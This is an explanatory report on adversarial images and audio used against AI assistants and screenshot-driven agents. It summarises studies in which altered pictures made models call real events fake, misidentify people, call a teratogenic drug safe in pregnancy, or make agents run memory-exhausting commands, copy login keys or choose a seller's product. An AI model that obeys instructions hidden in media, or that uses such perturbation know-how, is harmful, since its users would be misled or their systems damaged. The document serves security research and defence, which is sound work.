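# Adversarial images, audio and video online as a lasting hazard to AI assistants

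## What is adversarial media, and why could it be a lasting hazard?

Adversarial media are images, audio clips and videos that someone has altered so that an AI model misreads or obeys them, while people notice little or nothing. A computer search, called optimisation, chooses the alteration, which researchers call a perturbation. Adversarial media first drew wide attention for their effect on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, and for most of a decade they had few consequences outside the laboratory. AI assistants have made them a practical concern, because products such as ChatGPT and Grok take in pictures, and sometimes sound, as well as text. People ask them what a picture shows and may act on the answer. Some assistants are also agents, which click, send messages and run commands for the user. One altered picture on a public page could reach many assistants,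 and keep doing so for as long as copies circulate and models stay vulnerable.

### How a model reads a picture, and how a small change misleads it

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. In an ordinary colour image, each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. An assistant typically resizes the picture to dimensions that its model accepts. A neural network called an encoder then turns the grid into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content. Developers train such encoders to give a picture and a sentence describing it similar embeddings (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*). The language model receives the picture's embedding alongside those of the user's typed words and uses them all to generate its answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a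 time. Sound goes through its own encoder and also reaches the model as an embedding.

Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* illustrates the weak point with a photograph of a dog. The model looks for patterns in the numbers that make up the photograph, finding edges, then the texture of fur, then the outline of an ear. Slightly changing the numbers may make the patterns fit "cat" better, although the photograph still looks like a dog to a person.

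*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why slight changes to an input can be enough to fool a neural network. A basic operation in a network multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n input numbers and the weights have average size m. If each number moves by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. This rise can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is large. A colour picture 224 pixels square holds 150,528 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.03, the total shifts by about 45. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting it by about 0.1.

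In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found this gap between chosen and random changes. When they added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly. Changes optimised to cause errors were roughly a sixteenth as strong and made the network wrong every time.

A real network is a long series of such sums with other operations in between, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like a single sum for the explanation to hold. The question is still open, and others think the cause lies in what models learn. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions the possibility that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

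One of their recent papers, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), gives the textbook definition: an adversarial example is a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one and makes the model give a wrong output. In symbols, let x be the original picture, δ the perturbation, f the model and y* the output that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a δ such that

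f(x + δ) = y*, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The second condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The target output y* is a label such as "ostrich" for a classifier, but for an assistant it can be a whole sentence, or a way of behaving across many different questions. In a looser version of the attack, any wrong output counts as success.

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and researchers usually write it as a fraction of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest value. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel in the picture may change at once. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used 8/255 for most of their attacks on commercial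 assistants. They went up to 32/255, about an eighth of the range, for some pictures of medicine packaging, because models are good at reading printed words. The budget is only a rough guide to whether people will see the change, since speckle of 8 steps that is invisible in a photograph of gravel may show in a clear sky.

### Misperception, prompt injection and plain text

Public discussion tends to run together three different ways of misleading an assistant with a picture.

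A misperception attack makes a model perceive different content from what people see. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug associated with major birth defects, so that the image's embedding moved towards that of a prenatal supplement. ChatGPT then told the user that the drug was generally safe in pregnancy. The model broke none of its rules and answered honestly about the wrong product, so Zhang and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not defend against this kind of attack.

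In a prompt injection, the assistant obeys instructions in content that it was only meant to read, and a perturbation can carry those instructions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues blended instructions into pictures so that the model still described each picture correctly while following an order its user had never given. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) distinguish misperception attacks, which change the data in an image, from their own attacks, which hide instructions in it.

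A simpler attack uses ordinary text. Anyone can print an instruction on a picture, or make it so small or faint that people overlook it, and a model that reads text in images may follow it. This is also prompt injection, but it needs no optimisation, and a person or a text-scanning program can find the words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried it in 2023 on two openly available models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and it failed. Current models read text far better, so that failure doesn't show how they would respond. Plain text is not adversarial media in the sense used here, and a successful attack with printed words doesn't show that an invisible perturbation would have worked.

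A model's false answer does not by itself show whether an attack made it misperceive an image or used the image for prompt injection. Bailey and colleagues optimised a picture of a French village to have the same effect on LLaVA as a written instruction about the Eiffel Tower. The model then answered as though the tower stood in Rome, and when asked which river runs beside it, named the Tiber. This was a prompt injection, though the answers could suggest that the model had misperceived the picture.

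Attacks also differ in who carries them out. In a jailbreak, users try to get their own assistant to produce something its safety rules forbid, and an altered image can help them. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this from indirect prompt injection, which a third party carries out and which often harms the user. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack benchmarks, makes the same distinction. Public adversarial media threaten people who have only asked a question or set a task, so the rest of this report leaves out attacks by users.

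### From classifiers to chatbots

Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks of this kind back to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. The modern subject dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used optimisation to find changes that fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", made hard-to-see changes to assorted photographs until a well-known classifier labelled every one an ostrich. They also found that many altered images fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, an effect researchers now call transfer. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label a classifier gave a photograph, using a perturbation about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

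Thousands of papers followed. Sceptics reasonably doubted that the attacks mattered, since a person can check a classifier's label at a glance and an attacker can often confuse a camera with a sticker. Zhang and colleagues concede that this criticism was fair for years, but they argue that an assistant's fluent verdict is much harder to check than a label, and that the user has no sign that the model is responding as if it had been given a different picture.

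In 2023, adversarial attacks moved from changing the labels a model assigns to controlling the text it writes. That July, Bagdasaryan and colleagues steered LLaVA with images and PandaGPT with both images and sounds. In one form of the attack, the model returned text the attacker had chosen. In another, the altered file made the model state the attacker's instruction in its first reply. Chatbots feed earlier replies back in as context, so the instruction stayed in the conversation and shaped later answers. These were proofs of concept. The researchers had access to the models' internals (white-box access) and didn't limit how much they altered the files, and in the second form of the attack the user could read the instruction on the screen.

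In September, Bailey and colleagues measured how often such attacks worked on LLaVA, again optimising the images with white-box access. They tested one type, which forces the model to reply with a sentence the attacker has chosen, on 1,000 user requests that they had not used in the optimisation. An attack counted as a success only if the reply matched the sentence exactly. The success rate was 99% at a budget of 8/255, 94% at 4/255 and zero at 2/255. The Eiffel Tower attack was much weaker, with a success rate of 5% at 8/255 and 85% when there was no limit on the change. Images that forced a chosen sentence on one model had a success rate of zero on a model that had not been used in the optimisation. So by the end of 2023, a barely visible change to an image could make an assistant give the attacker's chosen reply whatever the user asked, provided that the attacker had access to that same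 model.

### Why one file could stay dangerous

An adversarial image that works whatever the user asks is a hazard outside the laboratory, because an attacker can post it online and leave it for any user's assistant to encounter. If the attacker needed to know each user's question, they would have to target victims one at a time. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford and Linz of agents that work from screenshots, lists social media posts, advertisements, PDF documents and desktop wallpapers as possible carriers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that even a chatbot with no web access can be attacked, because its user may find a picture interesting and upload it.

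Posting is also hard to undo. Other people save the file, repost it and take screenshots of it. The person who made it cannot recall those copies, and deleting the original from a platform does not remove them.

The deeper difficulty is that an adversarial image exploits a weakness in the model, not a bug in the software that opens the file. When a malicious file relies on such a bug, repairing the software makes every copy of the file harmless. An adversarial image is a valid picture made of legal pixel values, so a program that checks the format will find nothing wrong. The repair has to happen in the model or the system around it, where defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke. Bailey and colleagues found that on a standard test with small pictures and a budget of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack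 rose from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues still called the problem largely unsolved.

The hazard may not last, because companies replace their models often, and a perturbation that works on only one model stops working when assistants move to the next. Copies might then circulate for years without doing anything. The remaining risk depends on how well perturbations transfer to new models and how long people keep running old ones. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it indefinitely.

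### The chain of conditions

A lasting hazard can do little damage, because four conditions must hold before anyone is harmed. First, an assistant has to encounter the file, either because its user uploads it or because an agent captures it on screen. Second, the perturbation has to survive re-encoding, the resizing and compression that platforms and assistants apply to media they receive. Third, the model has to be susceptible to that perturbation. Fourth, the result has to hurt someone, and a wrong caption on a holiday photograph, for example, does not. The expected number of harmful cases is the number of assistants multiplied by the share of cases that meet each condition, counted among those that met the previous ones.

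Every number in this example is invented:

| Condition | Share that passes | Assistants left |
|---|---|---|
| In use | | 200,000,000 |
| Meets the file in a given month | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Perturbation survives processing | 1 in 2 | 10,000 |
| Model is susceptible | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| Result does harm | 1 in 10 | 50 |

The four shares multiply to one in four million, but 50 people still come to harm in a month. If copies kept circulating at the same rate and nobody repaired the model, 600 people would be harmed in a year. Repairing the model after three months would limit the total to 150, no matter where the copies had spread.

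Aichberger and colleagues make the same point, arguing that if agents become as common as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of systems. The arithmetic is right, but the success rate is assumed rather than measured, and the number of users is a guess about the future. A large number of users also doesn't help an attacker if one of the shares is zero. In the same study, the images did not work reliably on agents running a model that the researchers had not optimised them for.

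The harm would also be more uneven than an average suggests. Everyone on the same version of a product runs the same model, so they are susceptible to the same files. Suppose that all 200 million assistants in the table ran one model, and that the 1 in 20 were the chance that a given file works on it. The average would still be 50 cases a month, but one file in twenty would harm 1,000 people and the rest would harm nobody. Zhang and colleagues expect that attackers could test their files in private before posting them, in which case most of the files the public encountered would be ones that work.

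## What can an altered image make an assistant tell its users?

How much harm an altered image does depends on what the assistant tells its user. In early 2026, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested altered images on GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, two versions of Gemini 3, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, and on the Grok account that answers questions on the social network X. They had only black-box access, meaning they could not see inside the models, and they used a method about ten years old without trying to improve it. Their results therefore show what an attacker without special skills could have done to the assistants of that time. Some results are rates over dozens of trials, and others are single demonstrations, which show only that an attack can succeed.

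### An honest answer about the wrong picture

Zhang and colleagues call the threat AI authority laundering. People give little weight to a false claim from an unknown account, but more to the same claim from an assistant they trust. A misperception attack gets the assistant to make the false claim while answering honestly.

For this kind of attack to work, the assistant's answer must serve the attacker's purpose, and the user must notice nothing odd about the image. A large printed label stuck over a photograph might also change the answer, but the user would see it.

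The attack also relies on the assistant's reputation for honesty. When an assistant handles a picture, people may assume the picture is acceptable, and the team also exploited this assumption to get banned images past content filters.

### What even a perfect attacker could not do

To find the limits of such attacks, Zhang and colleagues imagined an attacker with complete control over the model's perception, which they call a perception oracle. The oracle chooses one image for the user to see and a different image, or a concept, for the model to perceive. In some settings it also chooses the question. The model then answers honestly about what it perceives. A real perturbation only approximates this control, so no misperception attack can achieve anything the oracle can't.

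Suppose an attacker wants an assistant with access to current news to announce that Elon Musk died today. A user attaches a picture and asks who died today. The oracle can make the model perceive anything in place of that picture, but it cannot make "Elon Musk" an honest answer, because the model can check the news and will find no such death. When the team showed Grok an altered headline about a dead billionaire, Grok rejected the story because it found no other support for it.

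The outcome changes if the attacker also controls the question. The user sees the same headline, the model perceives a portrait of Musk, and the question is "Who is this?" Grok correctly named Musk as the person in the portrait, but beside the headline its answer became a false report of a death, although Grok never stated that anyone had died.

This limit matters on X, where the person who posts a picture usually doesn't choose what strangers ask about it. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform. If the claim is in the text of the post and Grok can search for it, making Grok misread the picture helps the attacker only a little. An altered picture is a greater risk when Grok has to rely on it for the answer, as when users ask who somebody is, whether a photograph is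 genuine or whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

### Real events and famous faces

The test closest to everyday fact-checking used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Zhang and colleagues altered each photograph to move its embedding towards that of a phrase for false news. They then asked six models about each photograph's authenticity five times, which gave 40 answers per model, and used another language model to classify the answers. The share of answers calling the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. For seven of the eight photographs, every model called the event fake at least once.

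A second test used portraits of ten public figures, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift. The team made nine altered copies of each portrait, one towards each of the other nine people, for a total of 90 images. They asked four models to name the person shown. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both models generally decline to identify people.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
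|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not in this test | not in this test |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not in this test | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | excluded | excluded |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | excluded | excluded |

Keeping a model from naming the right person was therefore much easier than making it name a particular other person. The last column counts every answer without the right name, including those that gave no name, so the middle column better shows how often an attacker could falsely implicate a chosen person. The images in the table used a perturbation budget of 8/255. At 4/255, the models almost never gave the chosen name. How often they did also varied by pair. When the attack tried to make a model identify a man as a particular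 woman, it succeeded only 23% of the time, but the test included just ten people, so this figure is weak evidence.

The figures for historical events warrant more caution than those for faces because they come from only eight pictures, and repeating a question five times doesn't enlarge that sample. The published results also don't include the corresponding rate for unaltered copies of the photographs. That rate is probably low because the pictures are so famous, but assistants do sometimes call real press photographs fake.

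It is also unclear what the models were detecting. ChatGPT said the altered moon photograph "appears altered / synthetic rather than an authentic photo", and the file had indeed been altered. Separately, the team showed assistants an original portrait beside its altered version and asked which one had been manipulated. All of them chose correctly and pointed to the visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts could therefore be reactions to the noise and have little to do with the chosen phrase. A control with equally strong noise that wasn't designed to convey a phrase would show whether this is the case. Whatever the cause, the answer misleads a user who asked whether the moon landing happened.

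The team also altered screenshots of two news articles so that the models would perceive Musk. The first reported a drug arrest. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk as the subject in all five attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick named neither Musk nor the real subject, and GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to answer. The second was an obituary of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, with his name in the text. Every model except Llama named Musk in every attempt, including the two that had declined before, so declining to identify people gave only inconsistent protection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those two models refused the first time because the article was about a crime.

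A mistaken identity can also carry over into a later task. In a single demonstration, the team gave Grok a portrait of Musk and an altered portrait of the serial killer Ted Bundy, and asked for a picture of the police arresting the guiltier man. Grok drew Musk under arrest because it no longer recognised Bundy.

### Medicines, mushrooms and fish

The altered photograph of Roaccutane, the acne drug that ChatGPT called safe in pregnancy, misled five of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Those five called the drug safe in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave the correct warning. The attack also worked in the other direction. When the team altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, so that models would mistake it for Roaccutane, Grok warned that it could cause severe birth defects.

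All 25 answers were wrong, but they were all about one picture of one package. The result also doesn't show how the picture would reach a patient. People who photograph the medicine in their own cupboard give the assistant an unaltered image, so the attacker needs someone to ask about a picture they found online. People do that less often than they ask about their own medicine.

Two demonstrations with food could lead to harm more naturally. In one, a post recommended foraging for mushrooms and showed a photograph of a death cap, the species that causes most fatal mushroom poisonings. The photograph had been altered so that the model would see an edible oyster mushroom. Another user asked Grok to confirm the advice, and it did. In the other, Grok mistook a pufferfish in an altered photograph for an edible rockfish, approved it for home cooking and supplied a recipe. A reader who believed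 either answer could go looking for the species in the photograph. However, each is a single case, and the study gives no success rate for food images in general.

### Recommending the worse product

An assistant that compares products can mislead a shopper without stating anything the shopper could check. Zhang and colleagues showed the models a $50 watch beside a $440 Casio G-Shock, and every model recommended the Casio. When the team altered the cheap watch's photograph towards that of a Rolex, every model recommended the cheap watch instead. The same method can turn models against a competitor's product. All six models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung, but most switched to the Samsung after the researchers altered the Apple picture towards a toy watch made of candy, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

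These comparisons involve very few products, but they are better controlled than the test with historical photographs because the team also asked about the unaltered pictures. The recommendation changed while the question and the products stayed the same, so the perturbation is the obvious cause.

The researchers also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant. They took a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch, altered so that an AI model would mistake it for an Apple Watch. When asked to recommend one of the products, Atlas chose the candy watch and described it as "more premium" than its competitors. This was a single demonstration, and the researchers did not place a listing on the live site or have Atlas buy anything.

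A shopper who looked at the page would see the candy, but people use shopping assistants partly to avoid looking through listings themselves. The attacker therefore may not need to fool the shopper's eyes. The picture only has to pass as an ordinary product photograph if somebody inspects it later.

### Why searching the web did not rescue the models

Zhang and colleagues found that the altered images also worked on reverse image search engines, which people use to check a doubtful photograph by looking for matching copies. Google returned results about Musk for a photograph of Donald Trump that had been altered to be identified as Musk. For the altered portrait of Bundy, Google, Yandex and Bing all returned generic results. An assistant that used these searches to check itself would have received either support for its mistake or nothing useful.

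Many assistants don't search in this way. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbot models ten news photographs to trace. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that nearly all of them described each picture in words and then searched for those words. One mistook a kitchen in Morocco wrecked by an earthquake for one in Ukraine wrecked by shelling, because the phrase "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. If a model misperceives the picture, it searches for a wrong description.

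Searching did help when the model started from legible words. The ETH Zurich team returned to one of the altered news articles and asked what it said about the person. The model read the headline, found the full article online and gave the right name.

### What gives the attack away

Visible text is the main obstacle for the attacker, because the words can contradict the altered picture. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the photograph inside a news article, the attack failed on every model. Even with the larger image changes allowed for medicine boxes, the models often mentioned the real words on the packet.

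Long answers can also reveal that an image was altered, because an assistant that explains itself tends to name what it perceived. In its warning about Tylenol, Grok discussed Roaccutane by name. When Grok recommended a worn-out, unbranded pair of shoes over a new pair, it praised the worn-out pair's "Air Jordan styling". A user who asks for reasons is more likely to notice the alteration than one who asks only for a verdict.

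At 8/255, the changes were hard to notice in some pictures but apparent in others, especially at high resolution. The study did not measure how many people would notice them, so its claim that the images look normal rests on the researchers' and the reader's judgement. The researchers argue that an attack can still work if some viewers notice it, which is reasonable for a rumour or a product listing, where fooling a fraction of the audience is enough.

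The researchers also chose the pictures by hand to suit the attack. They say they did not select only the successes, and the tests on many pairs of faces support this claim, but the single demonstrations cannot show how often an attacker's first idea would work.

### How many people ask

Many people already ask assistants about pictures, and some of this can be counted because Grok replies in public. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. Grok answered about 62% of such posts. Estimates of how many ask it to check something vary with the definition, and *Grok in the Wild* puts the share at 21.7%. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found 17.8% in an earlier sample of 169,137 exchanges. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) searched for English-language requests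 to Grok and to a rival, Perplexity, and found 7.6%.

Most of these checks concern claims in words. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a tenth of all requests containing phrases such as "is this true". Of the requests Grok answered, 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. The search left out "is this real", the natural way to ask about a photograph, so the true share is probably higher.

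Together, these figures give a very rough estimate. If Grok answers 62% of 7.1 million posts a week, between 7.6% and 21.7% of its answers are fact-checks, and 5% of those concern the authenticity of media, then it judges between 17,000 and 48,000 images and videos a week. The sources cover different months and count different things, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The estimate also excludes people who ask Grok who is in a picture, which Bobek and colleagues classed as a request for information, and everyone who uploads a picture to a private chat.

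A single file can attract many of these questions. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, an analysis by the disinformation research group DFRLab. That is about one question for every 19,000 views. Had the video been adversarial, each reply would have been another chance for it to work, with no extra effort from the attacker.

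Grok's replies on X typically reach few people. Half of those that Bobek and colleagues studied had 44 views or fewer, and Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 views after two days. So the person most at risk from a false answer is usually the one who asked. That person is also likely to read it before any correction appears. Wack and Warren found that Grok typically replied within a minute, while only 3.3% of the posts users asked about ever displayed a Community Note, a correction written by X users. When a note appeared, it typically came seven hours after the first question to Grok.

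An assistant's answers can change what its users believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. The experiment tested ordinary AI fact-checks, so it doesn't establish that an answer falsified by an attacker would be equally persuasive.

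### Ordinary mistakes and induced ones

Assistants misjudge pictures even when no attacker is involved. In the Tow Center's test, only 14 of 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer, and every model called at least one genuine photograph AI-generated. CJR reported that one version of ChatGPT did so for six of the ten photographs. Assistants also still often accept fake images as real. In September 2026 Grok repeatedly defended an altered photograph of a White House dinner as authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it (*Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real*, IBTimes UK, 2026). The same month, *Never Forget, AI Slop Is Polluting 9/11 History on the Internet* (Novak, 2026) described chatbots insisting that an AI-generated picture of a rescuer at the World Trade Center was real. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got false answers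 about fake content from several models, in some cases after it had published corrections.

None of these cases is known to have involved a perturbation. The fakes were made to deceive people, and the assistants failed to catch them. Assistants did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which found that they handled 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia surprisingly well, though the questions tested claims in words rather than images.

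Ordinary errors tend to be inconsistent. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the airport's destruction within the same minute, so anyone who compared a few replies had reason to doubt them all. DFRLab found that Grok's answers improved once a Community Note appeared and it began to cite the note. Errors induced by an altered image can be far more consistent. Someone who doubted the first answer about the altered Roaccutane picture could have asked again, or tried four other models, and received the same false answer every time. Comparing assistants is a sensible way to catch random mistakes, but it works much less well against an image that misleads several of them in the same way.

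The attacker also chooses the error. The ETH Zurich team picked the person the models would wrongly name and the watch they would recommend, whereas an assistant that confuses two ruined kitchens makes a mistake that benefits nobody in particular. As ordinary errors become rarer, users have better reason to trust what an assistant tells them about a picture, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the remaining, deliberate errors more convincing. They conclude that platforms should not present such answers as authoritative. They reported their findings to xAI, Grok's developer, in February 2026.

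The most direct way to tell whether an alteration caused a model's error is to ask the model the same question about the unaltered file. If it calls a genuine photograph fake in 10% of attempts and the altered copy fake in 70%, the alteration accounts for the 60-point increase. Researchers can run this comparison because they made the altered copy themselves, but a user who finds the picture online usually has only one version.

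## What can an altered image make an agent do?

An agent fooled by an altered image may click, buy or delete something before its user looks, whereas a user who gets a false answer about a picture can still doubt it before acting. Researchers have built images that make agents run harmful commands, open websites nobody asked for and pick one seller's product over another's. Nearly all the successes with hard-to-see changes were against agents built on openly available models, by attackers who had access to the model's internals while they made the image. The strongest results on commercial models come from a different kind of attack, which places readable text in pictures.

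### How an agent works from screenshots

Agents that operate a computer or a browser repeat a few steps until they finish the task. First, software takes a screenshot. In many agents, a second program called the screen parser then finds the buttons, links and pictures, draws a numbered box around each and lists them in words. The model receives the marked screenshot and the list, along with the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and notes on the steps so far. It writes a reply, which usually contains some reasoning and a plan and ends with an action, such as clicking on box 14. Ordinary software extracts the action from the reply and carries it out, which changes the screen, and the agent takes another screenshot.

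The user writes the request, but strangers supply much of what is on the screen, such as posts on a social network, sellers' photographs on a shopping site, and advertisements on both. A downloaded wallpaper appears in every screenshot unless a window covers it. The model receives these pictures even if the user doesn't ask about them or look at them.

Attacking an agent is still harder than attacking a chatbot. The attacker controls only a small part of the screen and rarely knows what else will be on it or what the user has asked for. The attacker also has to get the model to write an action in an exact format, because the software ignores anything else.

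### A wallpaper and a social media post

Aichberger and colleagues tested whether one image could meet all these demands. They used Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer, with an agent running the smaller version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta. They altered either part of a desktop wallpaper or the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. In both cases, the altered area took up about a seventh of the screenshot. They designed each image to make the agent either run a command that overloads the computer's memory or open a pornographic website, which the team notes could get someone fired.

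The images made the model write the attacker's complete program, in the format the agent executes, so the model did not have to work out the steps from a goal. A trial counted as a success only if the output matched that program exactly.

The team first optimised each image for one task on one screen. They then made new images for 12 tasks and 12 screens at once, and tested them on 12 other tasks and 12 other screens. They repeated the tests at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to the probabilities it computed. The ranges below cover both aims and, except in the last row, both settings.

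| Test | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image made for one task and screen, tried on the same task and screen | 100% | 100% |
| The same image, new tasks on the same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| The same image, same task on new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Image made for many tasks and screens, tried on new tasks and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| The same image, with a different screen parser as well | 40–98% | 24–71% |
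| The same image in a Bluesky post, on new screens, met partway through a task | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The rise from zero to 100% on new screens matters most, because an attacker who posts an image can't control what surrounds it. But the new screens were similar to the old ones. The desktop icons moved but never covered the altered area, and the other posts in the feed changed but the altered one always came first. A post on a real feed may be anywhere on the screen, or half scrolled out of view.

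The last row is the closest to ordinary use. The researchers asked the agent to summarise the latest content on Bluesky, starting from a desktop with no open windows. The agent took between one and ten steps to reach the site, so the model's input included a record of its earlier actions. The researchers then inserted the altered post into their stored screenshots of the site. The image worked less often than at the start of a task, but it still took over the agent in roughly half of the trials. High temperatures give little protection in practice because they also make the agent worse at its task. At temperature 1, it failed to reach Bluesky in four out of five runs.

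### Writing a command and carrying it out

These percentages count what the model wrote, and a written command does not always have an effect. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced attacks from the altered image to the resulting damage. The researchers placed an altered image on web pages that looked like software guides, then gave agents running five open models harmless tasks that involved visiting those pages. The image was designed to make the agent do one of 15 things, such as copy the user's private login key, delete a folder of course notes or shut down a secure network connection. The researchers owned the pages and ran the agents on virtual machines that could be restored afterwards.

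Across 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's command in 84.5%. The agent's software recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the intended change to the computer took place in only 20.3%. How often the attack caused damage varied widely between models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model made for operating computers, wrote the command every time and would have ranked as the most dangerous by output alone, but it never did any damage because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, the damage occurred in 55.8% of cases.

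Some of this safety comes only from agents making mistakes, so more capable agents may carry out more of the commands. But the study doesn't clearly support that guess, since attacks caused damage about four times as often with the smaller of its two Qwen models as with the larger one.

When the attack did work, the user could easily have missed it. In one run the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for.

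The images were also very sensitive to position. In a separate check, the model wrote the attacker's command in 11 of 12 trials with the image in its intended position, and in none of 96 when the researchers moved it to eight nearby positions. This is a large obstacle for an attacker who posts to a feed, though a small one for someone who runs the web page. It also makes the fixed image position in Aichberger and colleagues' Bluesky test a more serious limitation than it first appears.

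The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Aichberger and colleagues counted an output as a success only if it was a complete program in executable form, so their agent's software should have rejected few of these outputs. Their success rates do not measure how often the program did what it was meant to do.

### Getting the agent to choose a product

A dishonest seller can benefit just by getting an agent to buy a product, without making it run commands. Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) studied this case early on in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, using realistic test versions of a shop, a classified-advertising site and a forum. Their attacker could alter one image on the page, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. Some images were meant to give the agent a false belief, for instance that a planter held more plants than it did, and others were meant to give it a new goal,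 such as leaving a comment.

The agent ran on GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, and used a captioner, a smaller open model that described each picture in words. By attacking the captioner, Wu and colleagues got the agent to carry out the attacker's aim in 75% of tasks. When they removed the captioner and used another attack, made without access to GPT-4V's internals, the rate was 21%, or 43% if GPT-4V wrote its own captions. The agent's weakest part was therefore the captioner, which anyone could download and study. In 2024, the best agent completed only 17% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, so the team limited its tests to tasks that the agent could do.

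*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a much more recent study from the University of Utah, is the largest test of this kind, with 2,250 tasks. It ran 1,710 of them on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, home services and tutoring, and 540 in a closed test shop. The attacker controlled one picture, such as a product thumbnail or a profile photograph, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The researchers kept only tasks in which the agent, shown the unaltered page, finished the job and chose something other than the attacker's item, so in every successful attack the perturbation changed the agent's decision.

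The attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, against 17.4% for the best of three earlier methods. An attempt counted as a success only if the browser carried out the click on the attacker's item; it was not enough for the model to write the reply the attacker wanted.

The difference arises because these agents refer to items on a page by number. Suppose a seller's rug is item 3 when the seller prepares an image that makes the model write "click 3". When a customer loads the page, the rug may have moved to fifth place. If the model still writes "click 3", the agent opens somebody else's rug, but a test that checked only the model's words would count the attack as a success. The agent's software also discards most of the model's reply, so an image can change the model's reasoning without changing the action. Judging attacks by the agent's action can also mislead, by making agents look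 safer than they are. Older attacks score badly on this measure, but Han and colleagues point out that this does not show that the agents are robust, since an attack designed for the whole process from image to action did far better on the same tasks.

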